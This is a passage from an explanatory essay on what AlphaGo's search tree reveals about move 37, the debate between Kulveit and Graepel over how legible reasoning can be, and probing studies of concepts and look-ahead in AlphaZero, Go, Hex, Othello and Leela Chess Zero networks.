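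Dean recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play the move. Some people suspected a bug, according to 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese article on the match and its legacy. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He said he had thought AlphaGo worked by calculating probabilities, but this move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

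DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and found the figure of one in 10,000. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, explains that this was a prior, the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human expert would play the move. Even "expert" is a little generous, since the policy network in the *Nature* paper learned from strong amateurs. That network's published accuracy measures its first choices, so it gives little idea of how reliable the network is about moves it considers very rare.

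A probability of one in 10,000 is less extreme than it sounds. At most 36 stones were on the board before move 37, so at least 325 points were empty. If the network gave 99% of the probability to ten candidate moves, the other 315 would share the last 1%, an average of about one in 31,500 each. A move at one in 10,000 would then be more probable than the average move outside the top ten. In that case, the low probability would mean that move 37 was one of hundreds of points where people seldom play in such a position, rather than that it was a blunder.

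None of these accounts gives visit counts or average values for move 37, so the course of that search is a matter of inference from the program's rules. The low prior would have delayed the first visit. In the worked example from the first section, $c$ is 5 and the favourite has a prior of 0.4. Suppose the favourite has taken nearly all the visits so far, and the unfamiliar move starts from the same average value. The search first tries the unfamiliar move when its bonus overtakes the favourite's:

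$$5 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N} = \frac{5 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{N}}, \quad\text{so}\quad N = 4{,}000$$

Here $N$ is the total number of visits to the position. With these numbers, the search runs about 4,000 simulations before it first tries the move.

After that, the move's average has to stay high. For roughly the first 40 visits, every simulation stops at the position right after the move, because the program hasn't yet added that position to the tree. The value network's estimate is the same each time, and only the rollouts differ. Then the position joins the tree, the policy network proposes replies for White, and the simulations start to spread over those replies. If one of them had been a clear refutation, the average would have fallen and the visits would have gone elsewhere, which can't have happened if AlphaGo played move 37.

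Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, thinks people misunderstand move 37 when they describe it as a flash of machine intuition. According to 机器之心, he argues that the policy network alone would never have picked the move, and that the search picked it because it led to a better result. He is right about the policy network. But the result was better only in the sense that the evaluations the search collected were higher on average, and half of every evaluation came from the value network, which is just as intuitive as the policy network. The value network's estimate of who was winning, combined with rollouts and a great deal of looking ahead, outweighed the policy network's estimate of what people play.

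### What a person can read off the tree

When a search ends, four things are available for inspection:

- The moves considered. Most legal moves have few visits or none. If a move has none, the record shows only that its prior was too low for the search to reach it.
- The visit counts. These show how the search divided its effort.
- The average values. These show how well each move turned out, and a reader has to weigh them by the visit counts.
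- The main line. Starting from the current position and following the most-visited move at each step gives the sequence that the program expects if both sides play well.

AlphaGo calculates its choice of move from the visit counts, so they can't be a reason invented afterwards, as a person's explanation of a move can be. Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who, in a documentary about the match, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". That is fair to say of the search, whose rules fit on a page, but not of what the millions of weights contain.

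The record also helps show where a mistake began. When Leela Zero failed to repair a broken ladder in the forum test, the counts showed that the search had hardly explored Black's escape. The mistake therefore began with the networks' first estimates of the escape, not with an error at the end of a long calculation, so someone trying to fix the program could start with those estimates.

The evidence for the main line, the part of the search record that looks most like an explanation, shrinks quickly with each move. If the most-visited move takes 60% of the visits at every step, a line that starts with 10,000 visits has about 780 left after five moves and 60 after ten. One move later, the count falls below the roughly 40 visits AlphaGo requires before adding a new position, and the line stops.

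How much a player learns from the line depends on where it stops. If it ends with the capture of a large group, the explanation is complete, because anyone who knows the rules can play through it and check. A player who doubts the line can also enter a different reply in Leela Zero or KataGo, which are freely available, and see how the estimate changes. This often reveals a tactical reason why the natural reply fails.

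The line of play the search records for an opening move like move 37 seldom ends in a clear result. The stone's value may depend on how a wall in the centre balances against territory at the edge dozens of moves later, far beyond the end of the line. The line stops in a quiet position, with nothing captured and most of the board still open, and the only sign that the position is good is the program's numerical evaluation. A player can infer that the program prefers this position to the alternatives, but not whether the reason is the wall, a weak white group nearby or something players have no name for.

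### The number at the end of the line

A small change in one of these numbers can decide whether the search examines a move at all. In the worked example, the search first tries the unfamiliar move B after 10,000 visits to the position. Suppose it evaluates B at 0.44. The bonus for B has now halved to 0.025, so its score is 0.465, well below the 0.522 of the familiar move A. The search goes back to A and, if A's average stays the same, doesn't try B again until the position has had about 73,000 visits. B would have needed a first evaluation above 0.497 to get a second visit immediately. That is a winning chance of just under 75%, compared with 72% for an evaluation of 0.44.

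The search record for B shows one visit and a value of 0.44. This correctly explains why AlphaGo didn't play B, but not why the evaluation was 0.44 rather than 0.50. The search never went beyond that position, so there is nothing further down the tree to consult.

In the 2016 program, luck could be part of the answer. Half of an evaluation comes from a single rollout, which scores either +1 or −1. For the total to be 0.44, the rollout must have been a win and the value network's estimate must have been −0.12. If the rollout had been a loss, the evaluation could not have been higher than 0, however good the position was, and the search would have dropped B for much longer. A person could work this out from the stored totals without learning anything about Go.

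AlphaGo Zero and the open programs modelled on it have no rollouts, which removes this source of luck but also the only part of the evaluation that a person could replay move by move. The network produces the whole evaluation, and the search record doesn't show how. The record doesn't explain the priors either, as Du's ladder experiment shows. If a ladder breaker made Leela Zero's policy network give a ladder move a low prior, the search tree would show that prior and probably few visits, but not the reason for them, which is the signal in channel 118.

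### Kulveit's argument about legibility

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment, has used AlphaGo to argue that there are limits to how transparent good reasoning can be. If someone demanded a justification for one of AlphaGo's moves, the search would provide an argument consisting of a sequence of board positions. The network would provide only something like a feeling about how promising each position is. This feeling depends on an enormous number of past games, and it is extremely hard to explain how particular games produced it. The search would therefore show part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but Kulveit thinks it would leave out the most important part.

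He then considers what would happen if people insisted on an explanation anyway. It would be easy to modify AlphaGo to find and present a few continuations that agree with the value network's evaluation. These might well convince a viewer. But the network would have produced its evaluation before AlphaGo chose the continuations, so the viewer would gain only a superficial idea of why the position is good.

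A program could find lines of play to support almost any verdict on a position. If each side wins half of the rollouts, 100 rollouts contain about 50 wins for Black. The program could pick three of those to suggest that Black is far ahead, or three of White's wins to suggest that White is.

Kulveit describes a similar pattern in people. Someone reaches a conclusion by intuition, produces a respectable argument for it, and keeps the conclusion when another person refutes the argument. This suggests testing a line offered to explain AlphaGo's move by refuting it and checking whether the program's evaluation changes. If a player refutes one of the hand-picked lines, the value network's output stays the same, because the network never used the line. If a player finds a strong reply that the search overlooked in its main line and makes the program examine it, the new evaluations change the averages,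 and AlphaGo may switch to another move. The main line is therefore a small part of the cause of the decision. If a move has had 9,000 visits, changing one evaluation from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers its average by about 0.0001. Presenting a single line as the reason for the move leaves out nearly all of the evidence that the search used.

The games against Pachi favour Kulveit's view that the unreadable part is the most important, since a large search lost heavily to a network on its own. But AlphaGo was far weaker when DeepMind removed everything except the policy network. The program needed both parts, and these results don't show which contributed more.

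Kulveit also thinks demanding justifications can do harm. A Go master who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would become a weaker player, and so would AlphaGo if it spent much more of its computing time on search and less on its networks. Someone might also refute a weak explanation and then reject the judgement behind it, even if that judgement was better than the explanation. He would rather people admit when a conclusion rests on a black box and describe the experience that went into it. DeepMind published this kind of information for AlphaGo, including the number of training games and the value network's error on games it hadn't seen. This information is a good reason to trust the network on average, but it can't show whether the network was right about a very unusual position, such as the one after move 37.

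### Graepel's case for the tree

Graepel sees AlphaGo's search tree as a model that other AI systems should follow. In an article for *MIT Technology Review*, summarised by 机器之心, he argues that AlphaGo reasoned and that language models don't. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. AlphaGo had both, because its networks supplied intuition and its search checked that intuition against possible futures. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, repeatedly. Writing out a chain of thought before the answer improves results, especially in mathematics and programming, but Graepel considers this the same prediction run for longer, without a separate mechanism to check it.

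Graepel has three complaints about language models. They keep no explicit record of the hypotheses under consideration and the confidence assigned to each. Their knowledge and their way of using it are mixed together in the same weights. And their written reasoning is often made up after the fact, so it doesn't describe how the answer was produced. AlphaGo, by contrast, kept a record of every position it had examined, with the networks' evaluation of each, and updated it as the search went on. Graepel thinks such a record matters most in fields like medicine, where people need to find out whether a wrong diagnosis came from a faulty inference, bad evidence or a false assumption.

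AlphaGo does well on the first and third of these complaints, because the search tree is an explicit record and the program's choice follows from it. It does only half as well on the second. The search procedure is separate from the networks, but AlphaGo's knowledge of Go is in the weights, like a language model's knowledge, and nobody can read the weights to find out why a fifth-line shoulder hit might be good.

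Graepel and Kulveit therefore agree on most of the facts about AlphaGo but want different things from an explanation. An engineer can often find a faulty evaluation using the search tree alone. A player who wants to understand why a position is good, and to use the idea in another game, needs to know what the value network responds to.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, objected on the social network X that all three complaints also apply to people. Nobody can inspect a person's beliefs directly, human knowledge isn't separate from human reasoning, and people make up explanations after the fact. He asked whether he himself counts as able to reason. Graepel answered that people don't reason well unaided either. They do better with pen and paper, and best when they follow the scientific method strictly, because a structured process protects them from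 their biases. Duvenaud replied that, by Graepel's definition, language models should be able to reason once they have similar tools, and asked if Graepel was planning to build that.

This exchange weakens the claim that language models don't reason, since it would be odd to deny that people do. The science on whether AI systems reason is in any case "far from settled", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The exchange weakens the claim about inspection much less, because the fact that people also give unreliable accounts of their thinking is no reason to rely on a language model's account. Another user on X pointed out that notes on paper extend a person's working memory and leave evidence of their thinking that others can check. Such notes are good evidence only if the conclusion actually depends on them. AlphaGo's search statistics meet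 this condition by design, but researchers have to test whether a language model's written reasoning does.

Duvenaud's guess about Graepel's plans was roughly right. Graepel left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and has founded a company in London, Metis Reasoning, on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. The company's white paper opens with move 37. Constantin describes the proposed system as keeping an explicit record of what it knows and how certain it is. A separate judgement system accepts a new claim only if the evidence supports it, and the proposed system chooses each step by how much it would reduce the uncertainty. In Graepel's scheme, language models can still propose ways to approach a problem, use tools and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim.

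Kulveit's problem could return in this last task. If a neural network decides whether the evidence supports a claim, the record will contain the network's output but not the reasons for it, much as AlphaGo's tree contains an evaluation of 0.44 without the reasons behind it. Go has fixed rules and a fully visible board, so a program can play a position out to the end and count the score. Graepel acknowledges that reasoning about the open world is much harder, because people know only part of the situation and often can't predict what an action will do.

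## Do networks trained by self-play contain human concepts?

AlphaGo's search record often ends in a quiet position with a numerical evaluation, and the reasons for that evaluation are in the network's activations. If the activations contain concepts that players already use, such as a ko worth fighting over, people can begin to explain the evaluation in familiar terms. Researchers test for this with probes, small models that predict a concept from the activations. The results are most interesting for programs like AlphaZero, which never saw a human game and so can't have learned human concepts by copying people.

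### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network keeps track of material, the total worth of each player's pieces. Players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The researcher collects thousands of positions, calculates how many points ahead the player to move is in each, runs the positions through the network and saves the activations of one layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those activations:

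$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the activations, while the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to the probe. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the sums come close to the correct answers, and it leaves the network's own weights alone. The researcher then scores the probe on positions that it hasn't trained on:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g(z_m))^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

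In this formula, $c_m$ is the correct answer for position $m$, $g(z_m)$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{c}$ is the average of the correct answers. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

For a small example, take a layer with only two activations and a probe with weights 2 and −1 and constant 1.

| Test position | Activations | Probe's prediction | Correct answer |
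|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2, 0 | 5 | 6 |

The probe is off by one point in positions A and D, so its squared errors add up to 2. The correct answers average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 20. The score is therefore 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the king is in check, the probe turns its sum into a probability. Researchers can rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1.

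Linear probes are deliberately weak. Which side is ahead in material follows from the board, so no layer can contain information about it that the input lacks. A large enough probe could work out almost any concept from the pieces alone, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. Because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a layer's activations, a high score suggests that the network has already done most of the computation. To check this, researchers also train probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights, and compare their scores with those of probes on the trained network.

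Even a high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have found something that only correlates with it. In Go, a probe for "opening" could succeed by estimating how many stones are on the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a stricter standard from recent philosophy, under which activations represent something only if they help cause the system's behaviour and help explain its success. Its example is a group of activations in a language model that tracked mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified these activations, the model described itself as the bridge.

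### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess suits this method because programmers have already written many human concepts into code. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used such code to label positions for AlphaZero's chess network. The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Many of the labels came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as material, king safety and mobility (how many squares the pieces attack). The team also wrote code for 116 concepts of its own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

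The positions came from 100,000 human games. The team trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 residual blocks, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. A penalty on the probe's weights pushed most of them to zero, so each probe relied on a small share of the block's activations. The team trained a separate probe for every concept at every block, and did so at many stages of AlphaZero's million training steps.

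In many cases the probes scored poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. In the trained network, the scores typically rose from one block to the next and levelled off after block 10. A longer early version of the study (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on which concepts the probes recovered.

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 steps on |
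| Can the player capture the opponent's queen? | High accuracy |
| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move? | High accuracy, still rising in late blocks |
| Stockfish's combined score for threats | Fairly low, and lower still in late blocks |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop | Low even at its best |
| Each player's total material | Already easy to read from the input |

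A few concepts scored close to zero everywhere, and pawn concepts were over-represented among them. McGrath and colleagues point out that the penalty on the probe's weights can hide a concept spread across the board, so the low scores don't prove that AlphaZero ignores pawns. For example, a channel might be active wherever a queen is open to capture. A probe limited to a few weights would cover the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, even though the channel contains all the information. Pawns are the most numerous pieces, so the penalty may affect pawn concepts most.

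A probe can also score low because AlphaZero evaluates something differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's score for threats depends on how serious each threat is, and AlphaZero may weigh threats differently. The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation support this idea. In 12 of these positions, the probe's evaluation was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The probe had found an evaluation in AlphaZero that was close to Stockfish's but not identical to it.

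Linear probes recover several concepts less accurately from AlphaZero's late blocks than from earlier ones. This happens with Stockfish's material score, for example, after about 100,000 training steps. The network may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Probing only the last block would therefore underestimate what AlphaZero computes.

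The team also tried to predict the value output itself from human concepts. The simplest version used only the difference in the number of each type of piece:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1 d_{\text{pawn}} + w_2 d_{\text{knight}} + w_3 d_{\text{bishop}} + w_4 d_{\text{rook}} + w_5 d_{\text{queen}} + b)$$

Each $d$ is how many more pieces of that type the player has than the opponent, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. By 128,000 training steps the weights, measured in pawns, had settled close to the values in chess books, although nobody had given AlphaZero any piece values.

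When Stockfish's broader concepts replaced the piece counts, material began to predict the network's value output at about 2,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats began to contribute to the prediction after 8,000 steps, and contributed substantially from 32,000. These results connect the concepts to the network's output, but they are still correlations.

Kramnik came to a similar conclusion by watching games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version at 16,000, which he attributed to better evaluation of material. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in evaluating king safety. Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they learn to judge an attack.

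### AlphaZero's openings and human history

The order of basic concepts looks familiar, but AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. McGrath and colleagues compared how widely White's first moves were spread at different times. Their measure was entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of first move $i$. White has 20 possible first moves, so an even spread over all of them gives $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to an even choice among $2^H$ moves.

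| First moves of | Entropy | Equivalent to an even choice among |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 moves |
| AlphaZero after a million steps (average of three runs) | 2.86 bits | 7.3 moves |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 moves |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 moves |

Early human players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero started by trying every move and dropped the bad ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AlphaZero's figures include games from early in its training, while the human records come mostly from fairly expert players. Only 135 recorded games cover the first four centuries. AlphaZero's training also adds randomness to its games, so it still sometimes plays moves that it would otherwise abandon.

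Much of the narrowing happened quickly, between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, when the policy's combined probability for four standard replies to the king's pawn opening grew from 20% to 80%. Many concepts became decodable around the same time, so AlphaZero may have needed a rough representation of material and mobility before it could tell good openings from bad ones.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero didn't always lead to the same opening. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are the pawn move a6 and the knight move Nf6, known as the Berlin defence. Many experts now consider them equally good. Two runs gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%, and two gave the knight move 92.8% and 88.9%. Each network strongly favoured one of the two moves, so at least some of what a single network learns is an accident of training rather than a fact about chess.

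### In what order did Go knowledge appear?

For Go, the AlphaGo Zero paper contains a similar but less detailed account, based on how the program played during training rather than on its activations. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) reproduce the paper's list of what AlphaGo Zero discovered after starting from random moves, which includes opening strategy, tactics, life and death, ko, the endgame, capturing races, the initiative, good shape, influence and territory. The list gives timing only for ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned much later in training, although they are among the first things human players learn.

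In 2017, players on a computer Go mailing list discussed possible reasons in a thread called *About the fact that ladders appeared so late*. One contributor argued that ladders are hard to learn in small steps. A program can start with simple life-and-death problems and move on to harder ones, but partly understanding a ladder is of little use. Another, Brian Sheppard, wondered whether the delay was a side effect of how the program represents the board, since convolutional layers are good at local patterns and a ladder can cross the entire board.

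In Leela Zero's trained network, the ladder signal appears within a few blocks, which makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. The mechanism is compact once learned, but training may have trouble finding it. Ladders also concerned Facebook's developers enough that they published a set of difficult ladder positions with *ELF OpenGo* (2019). We can't compare the 2016 AlphaGo on this point because its input already indicated whether ladders worked.

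### Predicting the words in Go comments

Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation to supply labels for ideas like influence. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took labels from human comments instead. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards came with 458,182 comments. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term.

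The team probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was the self-play network of ELF OpenGo. Each score below is the chance that the probe ranks a random position higher if its comment contains the word than a random one whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Self-play network |
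|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The networks may recognise an atari better than the low score for the word suggests, because commentators often leave an atari unmentioned when everyone can see it, and they sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote simple rules to label cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the board. With these labels, the average scores were 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network. The probes detected these patterns best from early layers and the commentators' words best from later ones, perhaps because later layers contain the more abstract ideas that people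 talk about.

Go terms were easier to predict than a set of 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a random one. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "eye" and "atari". The network surely has no special concept of "opponents", so the probe probably relied on the kind of situation in which reviewers use the word. The probes for Go terms may do the same to some extent.

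The two networks' scores across words have a correlation of 0.97. Like AlphaGo's 2016 policy network, the imitation network learned from human moves, so AlphaGo's activations would probably have given similar results. The self-play network did slightly better on most words, including "ko". However, it also received the recent history of the board, which may help with recognising a ko, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of self-play. The study did not test whether either network uses what the probes found.

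### Does the program act on the concepts?

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour to study a network that plays the board game Hex. Hex players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with a chain wins. One of the first ideas a beginner learns is the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them, where filling either cell would connect the pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the connection is safe.

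The team studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. For each of nine concepts, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without. To check that the probes weren't working out the concepts on their own, they also trained probes on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but leaves no meaningful Hex shapes. They then measured how much better the probes did on the real boards than on the shuffled ones. By this measure, the network encoded most of the concepts well.

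In the behavioural tests, the opponent attacked a pattern such as a bridge, and the program would lose unless it gave the right reply. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and with similar cells that a player should leave alone. It still wasted a move in 25% of these tests. The probes were also less successful with these concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a program trained only to win isn't rewarded for avoiding a pointless move that doesn't change the result. People, by contrast, care about dead cells partly because playing there is untidy.

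The program started to pass the behavioural tests before the probes started to improve, and the search improved before the policy network did. This fits how AlphaZero learns, because training makes the network imitate the search's choices. In this program, therefore, a concept seems to appear first in the search's choices and only later in the network's activations.

The combination of tests is stronger evidence than probes alone, but the team didn't change the activations to see whether the program then misplayed a bridge. A program could also pass every test for a connecting pattern by following the crude rule of blocking any chain that is about to win. The scores differed somewhat between patterns, so the shapes probably mattered, but the tests can't exclude this simpler explanation.

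### Black and white, or mine and theirs?

Research on Othello filled this gap and showed how much the results depend on the choice of concept. Othello players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Unlike AlphaGo, which learned to win, this network learned only to predict a legal next move. It received the list of moves without the board or the rules, yet its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

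Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while non-linear probes brought the error rate down to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white on the same network.

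A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

$$\text{colour} = m \times t$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ with any weights, but it can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the network stores both numbers perfectly. It can still recognise empty squares, which are about 53% of the total. Getting those right and guessing the colour of every disc would give about 76% accuracy, close to what the linear probes achieved.

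"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the task better than "black" and "white". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that the network alternates between playing Black and playing White, and that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. People think of the discs as black and white because they are painted that way. The designers of Leela Zero and AlphaZero had already encoded the input from the player's point of view, so this mistake would have been harder to make with those networks.

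Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}$$

Here $x$ stands for the activations, $p_{\text{mine}}$ for the direction and $\alpha$ for the size of the push. If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10 with it. When the team erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. These drops are causal evidence that the network uses the board, and the chess, Go and Hex studies lack such evidence.

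This account of the network is still incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appears. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler methods for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

### Are human concepts natural to the game?

One explanation for all these results is that the games favour certain concepts. A chess player who gives away queens will lose, whoever taught them, so any successful learner has a reason to keep track of material. Concepts also recur across networks, which supports this explanation. A second training run of AlphaZero produced much the same pattern of concepts as the first, even though its runs differed in their openings. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello,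 and all seven learned very similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

The evidence is strongest for concepts close to the rules, such as who owns a disc or whether a queen can be captured, which any competent player has to work out in some form. The evidence is weaker for ideas like influence or good shape, which people can't label exactly and for which the only evidence from activations comes from noisy comments.

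The sceptical explanation is that probes find human concepts because researchers train them to look for those concepts. An $r^2$ of 0.75 for Stockfish's evaluation means that AlphaZero's activations account for 75% of the variation in that evaluation. It doesn't measure how much else the activations contain, so a network could represent every concept in a chess textbook and still use most of its capacity for other things.

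McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns without choosing concepts in advance, by breaking each block's activations into 36 recurring components. Some were easy to interpret, such as the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square, but most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. The probe scores had already levelled off by the later blocks, so the second half of the network must be computing something that the chosen concepts don't cover, perhaps which move to play.

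The Othello network allows a more direct estimate of how much a human description leaves out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the direction of a probe by predicting the activity of individual units from the state of the board. Short rules, such as "this square is empty, the next one is theirs and the one after that is mine", described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer reasonably well, with an $r^2$ above 0.7. Switching off the units for a given pattern mostly damaged predictions that depended on that pattern. The other 55% of the units didn't fit such rules this well, even though this was one of the layers where the rules worked best and Othello is much simpler than Go.

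These failures may partly reflect the wrong vocabulary, as with black and white in Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* argues, more pessimistically, that networks often capture real regularities with variables that don't match the natural ones of their subject, and that they learn separate fragments rather than general principles. The Othello case is a reason not to conclude this too early, since the network's variables didn't seem to match the game's until someone tried "mine" and "theirs". But that fix was available because people already had words for those concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that studying a machine through human knowledge limits what people can discover, so it looks for concepts that humans lack.

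The sceptical explanation therefore doesn't refute the positive findings. AlphaZero's activations contain information that matches many human chess concepts, and that information wasn't there before training. But probes can't estimate how much of the network those concepts explain, and nobody has published such an estimate for a Go network.

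## Does the network look ahead even without the search?

If the network works out the next few moves while it computes its priors and evaluations, that part of the reasoning doesn't appear in the search tree. A person reading the tree would see a move with a high prior but not the sequence of moves that justifies it.

There are reasons to suspect that the network looks ahead on its own. AlphaGo Zero and its copies train the network to predict how the search will spread its visits, and a network that could work out a few moves in advance would predict this better. AlphaGo Zero's network also played almost as well without search as the 2016 program did with it. But strong players recognise many good moves at a glance, and the network might do only that.

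### Puzzles that a small network fails

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the open copy of AlphaZero for chess, looks ahead without the search. Even alone, such a network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

The version studied is a transformer, not a convolutional network like AlphaGo's. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. A head gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other.

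In one of the study's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of this rook move, the follow-up. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the follow-up while it is still choosing the knight move. The team guessed that it would hold this information on the follow-up square, h4.

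The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller chess network gave any of the player's correct moves more than a 10% probability, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply is to the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

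The findings therefore apply to sharp tactical positions, where look-ahead is most useful. In the comments on his forum post of the same title (2024), Jenner says the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

### The importance of the follow-up square

The first test was activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. For each puzzle, the team generated boards with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose a change that made the full network abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network. A change that only the stronger network responds to is more likely to involve look-ahead than an obvious pattern. The team then copied activations from the changed board into the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the winning move in log odds:

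$$\text{log odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the follow-up square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability $p$ from 50% to 13%.

For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the follow-up square, the square with the change and the square where the first move lands. This effect averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding control, because it compares one square chosen in advance with the most influential of about 61 others.

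The important information also moves between squares from layer to layer. Patching the changed square has the most effect in early layers, the follow-up square becomes important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square dominates in late layers. The opponent's reply doesn't show up in this way, and the team isn't sure why.

### From the follow-up back to the first move

To find what carries information from the follow-up square to the square of the first move, the team patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. For each position, this head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one that moves information from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square.

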